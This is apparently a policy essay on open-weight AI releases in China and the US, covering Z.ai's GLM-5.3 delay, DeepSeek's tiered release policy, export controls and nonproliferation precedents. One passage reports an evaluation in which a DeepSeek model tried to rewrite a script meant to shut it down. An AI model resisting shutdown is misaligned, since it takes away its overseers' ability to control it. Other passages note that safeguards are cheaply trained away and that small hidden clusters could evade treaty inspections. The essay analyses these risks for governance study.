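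Chinese officials may think they can safely wait to restrict open-weight releases. If the United States is about six months ahead, American developers should run into any extraordinary danger first, and Beijing would have time to block the next Chinese release. Waiting is reasonable if the danger is an accident that people notice, but it works less well if criminals are quietly using a model, and Beijing can't recall the models Chinese developers have already published.

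On 17 August, Webster asked whether Beijing would accept an open model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos. Within three months, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro had reproduced much of what alarmed people about Mythos, and Beijing let both companies publish them. If Beijing has a limit on how capable at hacking an open model can be, it is evidently above the level of these two.

A serious attack abroad did not change this either. In late September and early October, an intruder breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House report cites public accounts that the attacker used an open-source Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro about a month later. An attack on Chinese banks might have produced a different response.

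### The two-week delay of GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but withheld the weights. The company said the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned and that it wanted to strengthen the safeguards first, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026). By the company's own figures, the model's score on ExploitBench, a test of turning flaws into attacks, rose from 24.4 for GLM-5.2 to 54.4, and its two-hour result on ExploitGym, a similar test, rose from 29 to 105.

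*The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), a repost of a Wired article, reports that only trusted partners could use the model at first. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, who believed that no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying the release of weights. The researcher took the delay as a sign that Chinese companies were getting better at managing the risks of open weights.

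Z.ai published the weights on 28 August, so the delay added two weeks to the roughly four months since Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview. Some defenders may have used that time well, but the safeguards didn't improve enough to make much difference. Z.ai said it had added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is part of the weights, and Fasano and colleagues found the published model's safeguards easy to get around. According to the House report, removing them costs a few thousand dollars of computing.

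### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or APIs. The draft would exempt technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

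Because of the exemption, these rules would not restrict models that anyone can already download. They look better suited to keeping unpublished methods in China, and they came after Beijing ordered Meta to undo its purchase of Manus. In July, a contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* on Xi's speech had already wondered whether talk of export controls reflected worry about AI safety or about leaking know-how. The ministry says preventing misuse is one of its aims.

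The simplified licence could still limit releases. If a company has to apply before publishing a new model that uses a listed technology, officials can refuse. It is unknown how often they would, and the ministry says most AI technology will remain freely exportable.

### How DeepSeek will decide what to publish

DeepSeek published the most detailed Chinese policy on open weights on 3 December 2026. The company says it remains committed to publishing weights, but it will now approve hosted services and open releases separately, so a model approved for its website, where the company's filters apply, may not be available for download.

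Before either kind of release, DeepSeek examines the risks of cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. According to *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), evaluators establish for each risk what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the protections available for that kind of release reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

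DeepSeek then compares the model with the strongest existing open-weight model and with the leading closed ones. If r is the candidate's level of risk in one area, O that of the strongest open-weight model and F that of the closed frontier, the tiers are

L1: r < O

L2: O ≤ r < F

L3: r ≥ F

| Tier | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|
| L1 | The ordinary safety assessment |
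| L2 | An analysis of how close the model is to red lines, mitigations that preferably keep working after release, tests without filters, consideration of a phased release, and approval by the company's ethics committee |
| L3 | The same analysis, with a documented safety margin below the red lines, and committee approval |

DeepSeek assigns each area a separate tier. This is sensible, because a model with mediocre overall scores could still be the best available at hacking. *Beyond the Binary*, a February 2026 paper, had found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to publish an advanced model and proposed a tiered approach based on risk, so DeepSeek's policy helps fill a gap.

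The tests without filters are the most useful part. In November, Concordia AI published an evaluation of a DeepSeek model that the company had commissioned. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the model tried to rewrite a script meant to shut it down in 40% of trials without the provider's filters and in 12% with them. A developer that tested only the filtered version would have underestimated the risk of publishing the weights. But attackers can also train away a model's refusals, and published accounts of the policy don't mention testing for that.

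DeepSeek's thresholds move as other companies release models. If DeepSeek built a model slightly worse at hacking than Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new model would be in tier L1 for cyberattacks, even though AISI found Kimi K3.1 Pro comparable to Mythos 5. A dangerous capability that belongs in L3 when a Chinese company first develops it falls to L2 as closed models improve, and to L1 once someone publishes a stronger open model. In the terms used earlier, the tiers have a frontier target, and only the red lines could hold back a fixed capability.

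DeepSeek can defend this by arguing that one more weak model adds little risk when a stronger one is already available. The policy also requires estimating a release's cumulative and marginal contributions to risk, and DeepSeek says it won't release a model if the remaining risk is unacceptable. Even so, its release conditions depend heavily on the least cautious competitor.

DeepSeek also keeps a great deal of discretion because it relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits. That could matter for a model like GLM-5.3, which, by Z.ai's figures, beat Claude Fable 5 at finding flaws, by 84.5 to 83.8, but was worse at exploiting them. A DeepSeek model with the same profile could be rated L3 or L2 for cyberattacks, depending on which skill the evaluators emphasised.

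DeepSeek's own staff make the final decision. The ethics committee has at least seven members from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can invite outside experts, and the people who evaluate models must be organisationally independent of those who release them. DeepSeek promises to explain each release in a model card, the summary published with a model, but does not promise to publish its full analysis of the safety margin. Outsiders may therefore learn that DeepSeek found the margin sufficient without being able to check that finding. In *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, 刘 (2026) doubts that companies will always keep voluntary commitments that conflict with their commercial interests.

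### What the United States can do about foreign weights

The American government can't withdraw a Chinese model, but it can influence who uses it in the United States and how much it costs a Chinese company to make the next one. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found in mid-October that the government was relying on procurement bans, domestic competition and technical defences against distillation, with no general ban in place.

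US law already bans the Pentagon from procuring some AI. According to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, the law restricts the use of AI from DeepSeek, from High Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, and from other companies on certain government lists. The defence secretary can grant waivers for purposes such as research, evaluation and counterterrorism (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

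Congress is considering further procurement limits in the China FIREWALL Act and in section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill for 2027, *Senate Bill 4784* (U.S. Senate, 2026). The committee responsible sent the defence bill to the full Senate in June, and the House has passed its own version. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), the combined text was still to come on 4 December, so it was unclear whether section 1651 would survive.

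Such bans protect government systems from hidden flaws and from dependence on a foreign supplier. They don't affect criminals or private companies without government contracts. A wider ban on use would be hard to enforce. The House committees, which questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and the coding company Anysphere, found that Chinese models are widely used in the American economy but hard to track, because anyone can adapt a model, rename it and build it into another product. Even removing Huawei's equipment, which was visible, from American telephone networks required a $5 billion programme.

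Sanctions put pressure on developers. The Commerce Department's Entity List restricts American exports to the companies on it, and Zhipu (Z.ai) was already on it when it published GLM-5.3. Listing may make it harder for a company to get chips, but it doesn't stop the company from publishing a model's weights or anyone else from downloading them. Zhou reports that, by mid-October, the government had not listed any Chinese developer over distillation. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, H.R. 8283, would punish foreign companies that extract capabilities from American models. PixelMind AI's *Congress Pushes to Sanction Chinese Firms Stealing American AI Models* describes the bill as advancing in the House. The bill would reach only developers that the government could link to such extraction, so it would not cover a company that built a dangerous model without copying anyone.

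The government could also restrict companies that host Chinese models. A ban would affect many law-abiding customers, while attackers could turn to a foreign cloud or a smaller model. If American sites for sharing models had to remove the files, Chinese companies could still publish them on ModelScope, Alibaba's equivalent of Hugging Face. A narrower rule might be more useful. It would let hosts keep offering the models but require the hosts to screen users' requests for signs of an attack. No general rule of either kind was in force by early December.

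The most popular idea in Washington is to compete with Chinese open-weight models. The House committees conclude that businesses choose them because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as frontier models, and that the United States has no open-weight alternative that matches them on price and performance. Their first recommendation is to build one. In September, Congress was advancing a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

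American open-weight models would reduce dependence on China and give the US government some influence over what developers publish. But they would do little against misuse, because a criminal can use an American open model as easily as a Chinese one. The government's voluntary review of AI models reportedly omits open ones, so the government may not catch an especially dangerous one before release. A strong American release could even loosen Chinese restraint, because DeepSeek's policy is to compare its models with the strongest open-weight model available. If an American model raised that standard, some DeepSeek models would move from L2 to L1.

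### Whether both countries are starting to limit releases

For now, Chinese companies' actions support the futility argument more strongly than their statements contradict it. Z.ai waited two weeks. Moonshot then published a model with hacking capabilities close to those of Mythos 5, and the government allowed it. If an American official had restricted a model this autumn in the hope that China would withhold an equivalent, the plan would have failed within months.

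Some evidence supports the more hopeful view that fear of misuse is leading both countries to adopt similar limits without a formal agreement. Chinese companies, like American ones, depend on banks, hospitals and power grids that run on vulnerable software. In less than four months, one leading Chinese developer delayed a release for safety reasons and another set conditions for all its future releases. 刘 groups DeepSeek's policy with OpenAI's pause in some internal training and Anthropic's decision to postpone training its next model until January. The two governments have also started to discuss AI risks.

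These developments have other possible explanations. Announcing that a model is too good at hacking to release attracts publicity, and that motive is more plausible if the company releases the model two weeks later. Export controls can protect trade secrets as well as the public. A company that wants more API revenue could also cite safety as a reason to close its best models. For limiting the spread of dangerous models, the motive matters less than the result, but it affects how long the restraint will last. A company that closes a model for profit may reopen it when a competitor takes its customers, as Alibaba's return to open releases suggests.

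Restraint is also fragile when each company's rules depend on what the others publish. If DeepSeek withholds a model and Moonshot releases a stronger one, DeepSeek gains nothing by waiting, and its own policy makes it easier to publish. A requirement from Beijing that applied to every developer would solve this problem within China, but it would still need reliable tests. CNAS (2026) warns that an open model cleared under a poorly set threshold spreads around the world.

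On 5 December, DeepSeek's policy was two days old and the company hadn't yet withheld a model under it. A stronger sign of change would be a Chinese company matching the best closed models in hacking or biology and keeping its weights private for many months, while its competitors did the same. Until that happens, an American government that restricts a model should assume it has roughly the usual lag to prepare, and have patches and other defences ready before the lag ends.

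## What a lasting international regime would have to do

One country's restriction on a capability works only until a developer elsewhere catches up. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A joint American and Chinese pause might last a couple of years before another country caught up. A regime meant to last longer has to cover nearly every country and cope with the falling cost of each capability.

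### The escalation argument

In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that a government serious about nonproliferation would have to control more than chips. Chip controls don't affect models that people can already download, so the government would next have to restrict open weights. It would then have to restrict API access to capable closed models, through licences that give officials continuing authority over releases. Controls on published research could follow, and perhaps limits on researchers' movement between countries. The essay argues that defenders of nonproliferation who can't say where they would stop should expect the demands for control to keep growing.

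The demands on the regime would grow because the same AI task takes less computing power over time. Toner compares this to an imaginary bomb that needs less uranium every year, and writes that a task that needs a world-class cluster often needs only a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later.

The American and Chinese governments have already tried most of these steps. The United States restricts chips, and in June 2026 it briefly restricted access to two of Anthropic's hosted models. China limits the travel of leading AI staff and has proposed export controls that could cover unpublished methods. These measures show that governments are willing to go this far, but they don't show that chip controls forced them to, because rivalry explains the measures at least as well as falling costs do.

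How many of the steps are necessary depends on the regime's purpose. If the aim is to keep a fixed capability from criminals, restricting open weights is hard to avoid, because criminals who can download a model don't have to pay to train one. The restriction could still be limited to models above some level of danger.

General limits on API access are less necessary. A developer can refuse dangerous requests and close accounts, and a government can require this without licensing every customer. Distillation weakens this argument, because a rival can train its own model on the outputs it gets through the API. But inspectors can look for that training run as long as it needs a large cluster.

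Limits on publication mainly affect how long the regime can last. Suppose that a capability takes 100,000 chips for a month today and that the compute it needs falls sixfold a year. After 18 months it would take about 6,800 chips, which is still a conspicuous cluster. After five years it would take about 13. A policy meant to give hospitals and power companies 18 months to prepare can therefore leave research alone, but one meant to last for decades has to limit publication too.

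The case for restricting researchers' movement is the weakest. Methods also spread through papers and files, and China already has plenty of experts. A regime that had to stop certain research could ban the work itself and leave people free to travel.

Kapoor and Narayanan are therefore mostly right about a permanent regime, but a temporary one could restrict open weights and go no further. In one of their own examples, lawmakers narrowed a restriction before passing it. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, a Senate bill would at first have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information online, but the version that passed applied only to people who knowingly helped a crime.

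### How nuclear controls held

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. A secret study by his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had named eight countries that might get them by 1973, but only China and Israel did. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at Longview Philanthropy, recounts this history in Asterisk magazine. Ten countries have now built nuclear weapons, and nine still have them because South Africa dismantled its six.

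A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either takes large, specialised plants. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) attributes the success of nuclear monitoring to the difficulty of getting this material and the visibility of the plants. Assembling the finished weapon is much harder to detect, because a small laboratory may be enough.

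The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 added a bargain in which states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, they got help with civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear states would negotiate towards disarmament. Both superpowers also protected allies that gave up nuclear ambitions, so a country such as West Germany had less need of its own bomb.

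The nuclear regime started weak. France and China stayed out at first, and inspectors mostly checked what governments chose to declare. India's test in 1974 led exporters to tighten their rules. After the Gulf War of 1991, the IAEA responded to the discovery of Iraq's secret programme by seeking wider powers, which about 140 states have accepted. Robichaud draws the hopeful lesson that weak rules can become stronger. But strengthening these rules took three decades. McNamara worried that the cost of a bomb "may come down by a factor of two to five times". The compute needed for a given AI capability, if it falls sixfold a year, drops that much in less than a year.

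Robichaud also gives most of the credit to political choice. About two dozen countries could build a nuclear bomb fairly quickly but have decided it isn't worth doing. It is hard to imagine so many governments deciding they don't want advanced AI, though they might agree to give up a particular kind that frightened them.

### How encryption controls failed

In the 1990s the US government classed strong encryption software as a munition, so companies needed a licence to export it. It also proposed that encryption products include a back door for investigators. It opened a criminal investigation of Phil Zimmermann, whose free encryption program, PGP, had spread abroad soon after its release in 1991. Supporters printed PGP's source code in a book, which Americans could legally export, and volunteers overseas scanned it back into a computer.

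Prosecutors dropped the case in 1996, and later that year President Clinton took most commercial encryption off the munitions list. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that source code was protected speech, although it later withdrew the opinion for a rehearing. The government allowed most exports in 2000. By then online shopping and banking depended on encryption.

While they lasted, US export controls on encryption led many American companies to sell products abroad with 40-bit keys, which have only about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1995 a French student with access to about 120 workstations found one of these keys in eight days. Law-abiding businesses therefore got weak protection, while anyone determined to hide something could use the encryption program PGP. A ban on open weights could likewise restrict law-abiding businesses without stopping determined users if downloads remained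 available abroad.

### Which precedent fits AI

AI resembles nuclear technology when a developer trains a frontier model and encryption once somebody has published the weights.

| | Nuclear weapons | Encryption | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce physical input | Enriched uranium or plutonium | None | Chips, for frontier training |
| What people can copy | Designs | The whole product | Weights and published methods |
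| What inspectors can see | Enrichment and reprocessing plants | Almost nothing | Large clusters, but not small ones |
| Main civilian use | Electricity | Commerce and private communication | Work in almost every industry |

Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, reject the nuclear comparison because AI has far more uses, it has no input that a group of suppliers can reliably withhold, and its military value rises gradually with performance. Even one crude nuclear bomb, by contrast, transforms a country's position. They prefer to build on bodies that set standards for widely available technology, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

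The argument about uses is persuasive, because any limit on AI also restricts honest users. The argument about inputs holds for running a published model but is too strong for frontier training. A regime could even benefit from the fact that AI's value increases gradually with capability. A country that secretly trained a model two years behind the frontier might gain little, whereas one secret bomb can ruin a nuclear agreement.

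Allison and Herzog are mainly concerned with AI helping states to build nuclear weapons, but their model of detection is useful here too. They define

RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t)

where RAI stands for relative advantage index, P is a cheater's ability to hide and D is the inspectors' ability to find. They assume that P rises smoothly because companies keep improving tools that cheaters can also use, while D jumps after a crisis such as the discovery in Iraq. An AI regime would probably face the same problem, since better training methods arrive all the time and governments seldom give inspectors new powers until something has gone wrong.

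### A draft agreement in detail

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have written the full text of a treaty to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence. They define this as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The United States and China would lead the coalition, and a technical body would run inspections.

**Training limits.** The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and further training of existing models that uses more than 10^23 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, who would check that the code used only approved techniques. DeepSeek trained V3 with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the ban would rule out training models of a kind already common in 2025. Scher and colleagues chose such a low limit partly to leave a margin in case training methods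 improve. The head of the technical body could lower the limit immediately for 30 days, after which the United States and China would have to agree to keep it lower.

That margin disappears quickly. If efficiency has improved sixfold since the draft came out in November 2025, 10^24 FLOP now achieves what took 6 × 10^24 then, which is twice the compute used to train V3. To have its original effect, the limit would have to fall to about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP. The draft presents its numbers as guesses that negotiators should revise, but the limit would keep going out of date while they negotiated.

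**Chip consolidation.** Every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to move to a declared site, or become one, within 120 days. Owners would keep their chips and could go on running existing models. Monitors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. The limit of 16 is meant to make secret training too slow to be useful, as the draft's own estimates show:

| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10^22 FLOP | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | When authorities expect to have registered it |
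|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |

The smallest clusters are the weak point. Scher and colleagues admit that finding clusters of under 100 chips may be quite difficult, and their timetable for the smallest ones runs well past the 120-day deadline. A hundred hidden sites with 16 chips each could together reach 10^24 FLOP in about a week if no computing time were lost to the connections between them. Real connections would lose a good deal, but even a tenth of that speed would be fast enough. Under the draft, linked chips count as one cluster, so this would be illegal, but inspectors would still have to find the sites.

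Of the draft's provisions, the **research limits** deal most directly with falling costs. Scher and colleagues use the finding from Ho's 2024 study that compute needs fall threefold each year. Unless that decline stops, inspectors will have to find clusters a third as large each year, until home computers can train dangerous models. At that rate, a model that needs 10^24 FLOP today would drop below the 10^22 reporting limit in about four years. The draft would therefore ban research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with research on better AI chips and on training across scattered sites.

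To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to frontier work. An intelligence agency could watch that many people, though doing so would be very intrusive. The agency might still miss a small team with one good idea. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the compute needed about sevenfold, roughly two years of progress at the usual rate.

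A declared data centre could also use existing AI models to do forbidden research while appearing to serve ordinary customers. The draft treats this as a minor problem because the models of August 2025 didn't seem capable enough. That judgement looks dated now that AI agents write much of the software used in training.

The draft and the critics agree that a lasting regime would have to control research. Kapoor and Narayanan treat this as a reason not to start one, while Scher and colleagues accept it because they think the alternative could be human extinction. People who worry mainly about hackers have much less reason to accept it.

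Under the draft, a country could request an inspection of a suspected site, and the host would have 24 hours to grant access. But the executive council, initially the United States and China, would have to approve each inspection unanimously, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory. The draft relies on spies, satellites and whistleblowers to make up for this, and would offer whistleblowers asylum.

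Punishment would start with measures such as sanctions and could escalate to cyberattacks or air strikes on data centres. A country that withdrew would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. These threats might deter a small state, but neither the United States nor China could safely bomb the other's data centres. Scher and colleagues mention switches that would let each side shut down the other's chips. Toner doubts that location checks and similar chip features can stop terrorists, but finds them more promising for verifying an agreement between the two countries.

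Even if every part of the agreement worked, it would do little about existing open-weight models. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody can stop people from using them, so the draft only limits how much further anyone may train them. A criminal who already has Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, would still have it. The agreement would work better against capabilities that no model has yet.

### What the United States and China have agreed

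Scher and colleagues suggest starting with joint declarations, hotlines and exchanges of information. The United States and China took up some of this in September 2026, when they agreed in writing to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' nearly identical texts, which describe the dialogue as an exchange of views on risks and benefits. The quoted passages set no limits on chips, training or the release of model weights.

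China and the United States also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). They had already held a first round of AI talks, even as Trump publicly rejected guardrails (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should remain "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) suggests that they remained far apart.

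The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a more specific agreement, that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Voice of America (2026) did not find it in any written statement released after the talks, and Udinmwen (2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*) notes that neither side has explained how it would work. The agreement concerns how armies use AI, not who can obtain it.

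The United States and China are still opponents on chips. The American rule on renting computing power to Chinese companies took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips and export controls among the unresolved disputes. The incident channel could still prove useful. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, five years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty, though nobody could have known then that a treaty would follow.

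### Whether two rivals could restrict everyone else

The United States and China might be able to limit the spread of AI to others without trusting each other, much as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear weapons. The two superpowers began serious negotiations on nonproliferation in 1965, and each discouraged its own allies from building a bomb. Meanwhile they kept enlarging their own arsenals, and at the end of the Cold War they had 57,000 nuclear weapons aimed at each other.

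For AI, the United States and China could each start with what they already control. American companies own most of the world's AI computing power, and Washington has a lot of influence over the Taiwanese, Dutch and South Korean companies in the chip supply chain. Beijing has authority over Huawei and the developers of most leading open-weight models. If Washington kept large clusters out of other countries and both governments stopped their companies from publishing models above an agreed level of danger, most other states and nearly all criminals would lose their easiest routes to new capabilities. Scher and colleagues think a determined coalition led by the two countries could bring in other potential developers or suppress their work.

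Such an arrangement needs much less inspection than a limit on the training that the United States and China do themselves. If a company in either country published a forbidden model, the other government would know within hours. Large exports of chips are also harder to hide than a training run inside a military base. If one side cheated, the other could suspend its own restrictions, and it would not have given up any of its own research.

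Neither government has shown much interest in this. Open models win China influence abroad, and either country could gain an ally by supplying what the other refused. Other governments would also want something in return. The draft offers members monitored chips and continued use of existing AI, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty offered civilian nuclear technology. That might satisfy countries that mainly want to use AI, but France, for example, has its own AI developer and would give up more.

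The arrangement would also let the United States and China keep improving their methods, some of which would leak or appear in papers. If compute needs keep falling sixfold a year, many countries could train today's frontier models within about three years on chips they already have. To delay this much longer, the two powers would also have to restrict their own research, and each would need a way to verify that the other was complying.
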